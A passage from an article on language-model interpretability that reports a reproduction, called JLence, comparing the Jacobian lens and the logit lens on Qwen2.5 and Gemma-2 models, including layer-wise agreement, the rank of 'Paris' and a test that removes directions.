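*JLence*, a reproduction on four open models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, found the same three depth zones as in Sonnet. Agreement between the lens readout and the model's own next token is near zero at first, rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps at the end. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matches or beats the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens has 10.7 percent agreement at layer 19 of 28, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9B, it has 11 to 14 percent agreement over layers 19 to 26 of 42, compared with 6 to 8 percent for the logit lens.

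Together with the GPT-2 results, these results suggest that the Jacobian lens becomes more useful as models grow. But it fell behind again on Sonnet, which is presumably much larger, on a measure that compares the entire distribution rather than just the top word.

*JLence* also tracked the rank of "Paris" on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

| Model | Rank of "Paris" with the Jacobian lens | Logit lens still noisy until |
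|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28 layers | Top five in layers 7 to 13 | About layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | 11 to 61 by layers 8 to 10 | About layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | About 89 by layers 7 to 8 | About layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 42 layers | First by layer 25 | Layer 31 |

In three of the models, "Paris" is near the top of the vocabulary at 25 to 29 percent of the depth, well before the 38 percent boundary in Sonnet. The prompt is easy because the Eiffel Tower is closely associated with Paris, and the model may not need to represent France as an intermediate step. In the spider example from *J-Space*, the concept first appears much later, at layer 21 of 34 (62 percent) in Gemma 3 4B. A concept can't appear before the model has computed it at that position, so the first layer that shows it depends on the prompt as well as the lens.

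Readable words also don't guarantee that the lens directions are especially important to the model's reasoning. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, *JLence* removed the 40 strongest lens directions from layers 15 to 32. This lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 percent, while removing 40 random directions lowered it by 31.8 percent. In Sonnet, Gurnee and colleagues had found that removing the active lens directions hurt multi-step reasoning far more than routine text prediction. The results may differ because of model size, or because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions separately for each position while *JLence* used one fixed set in this test.
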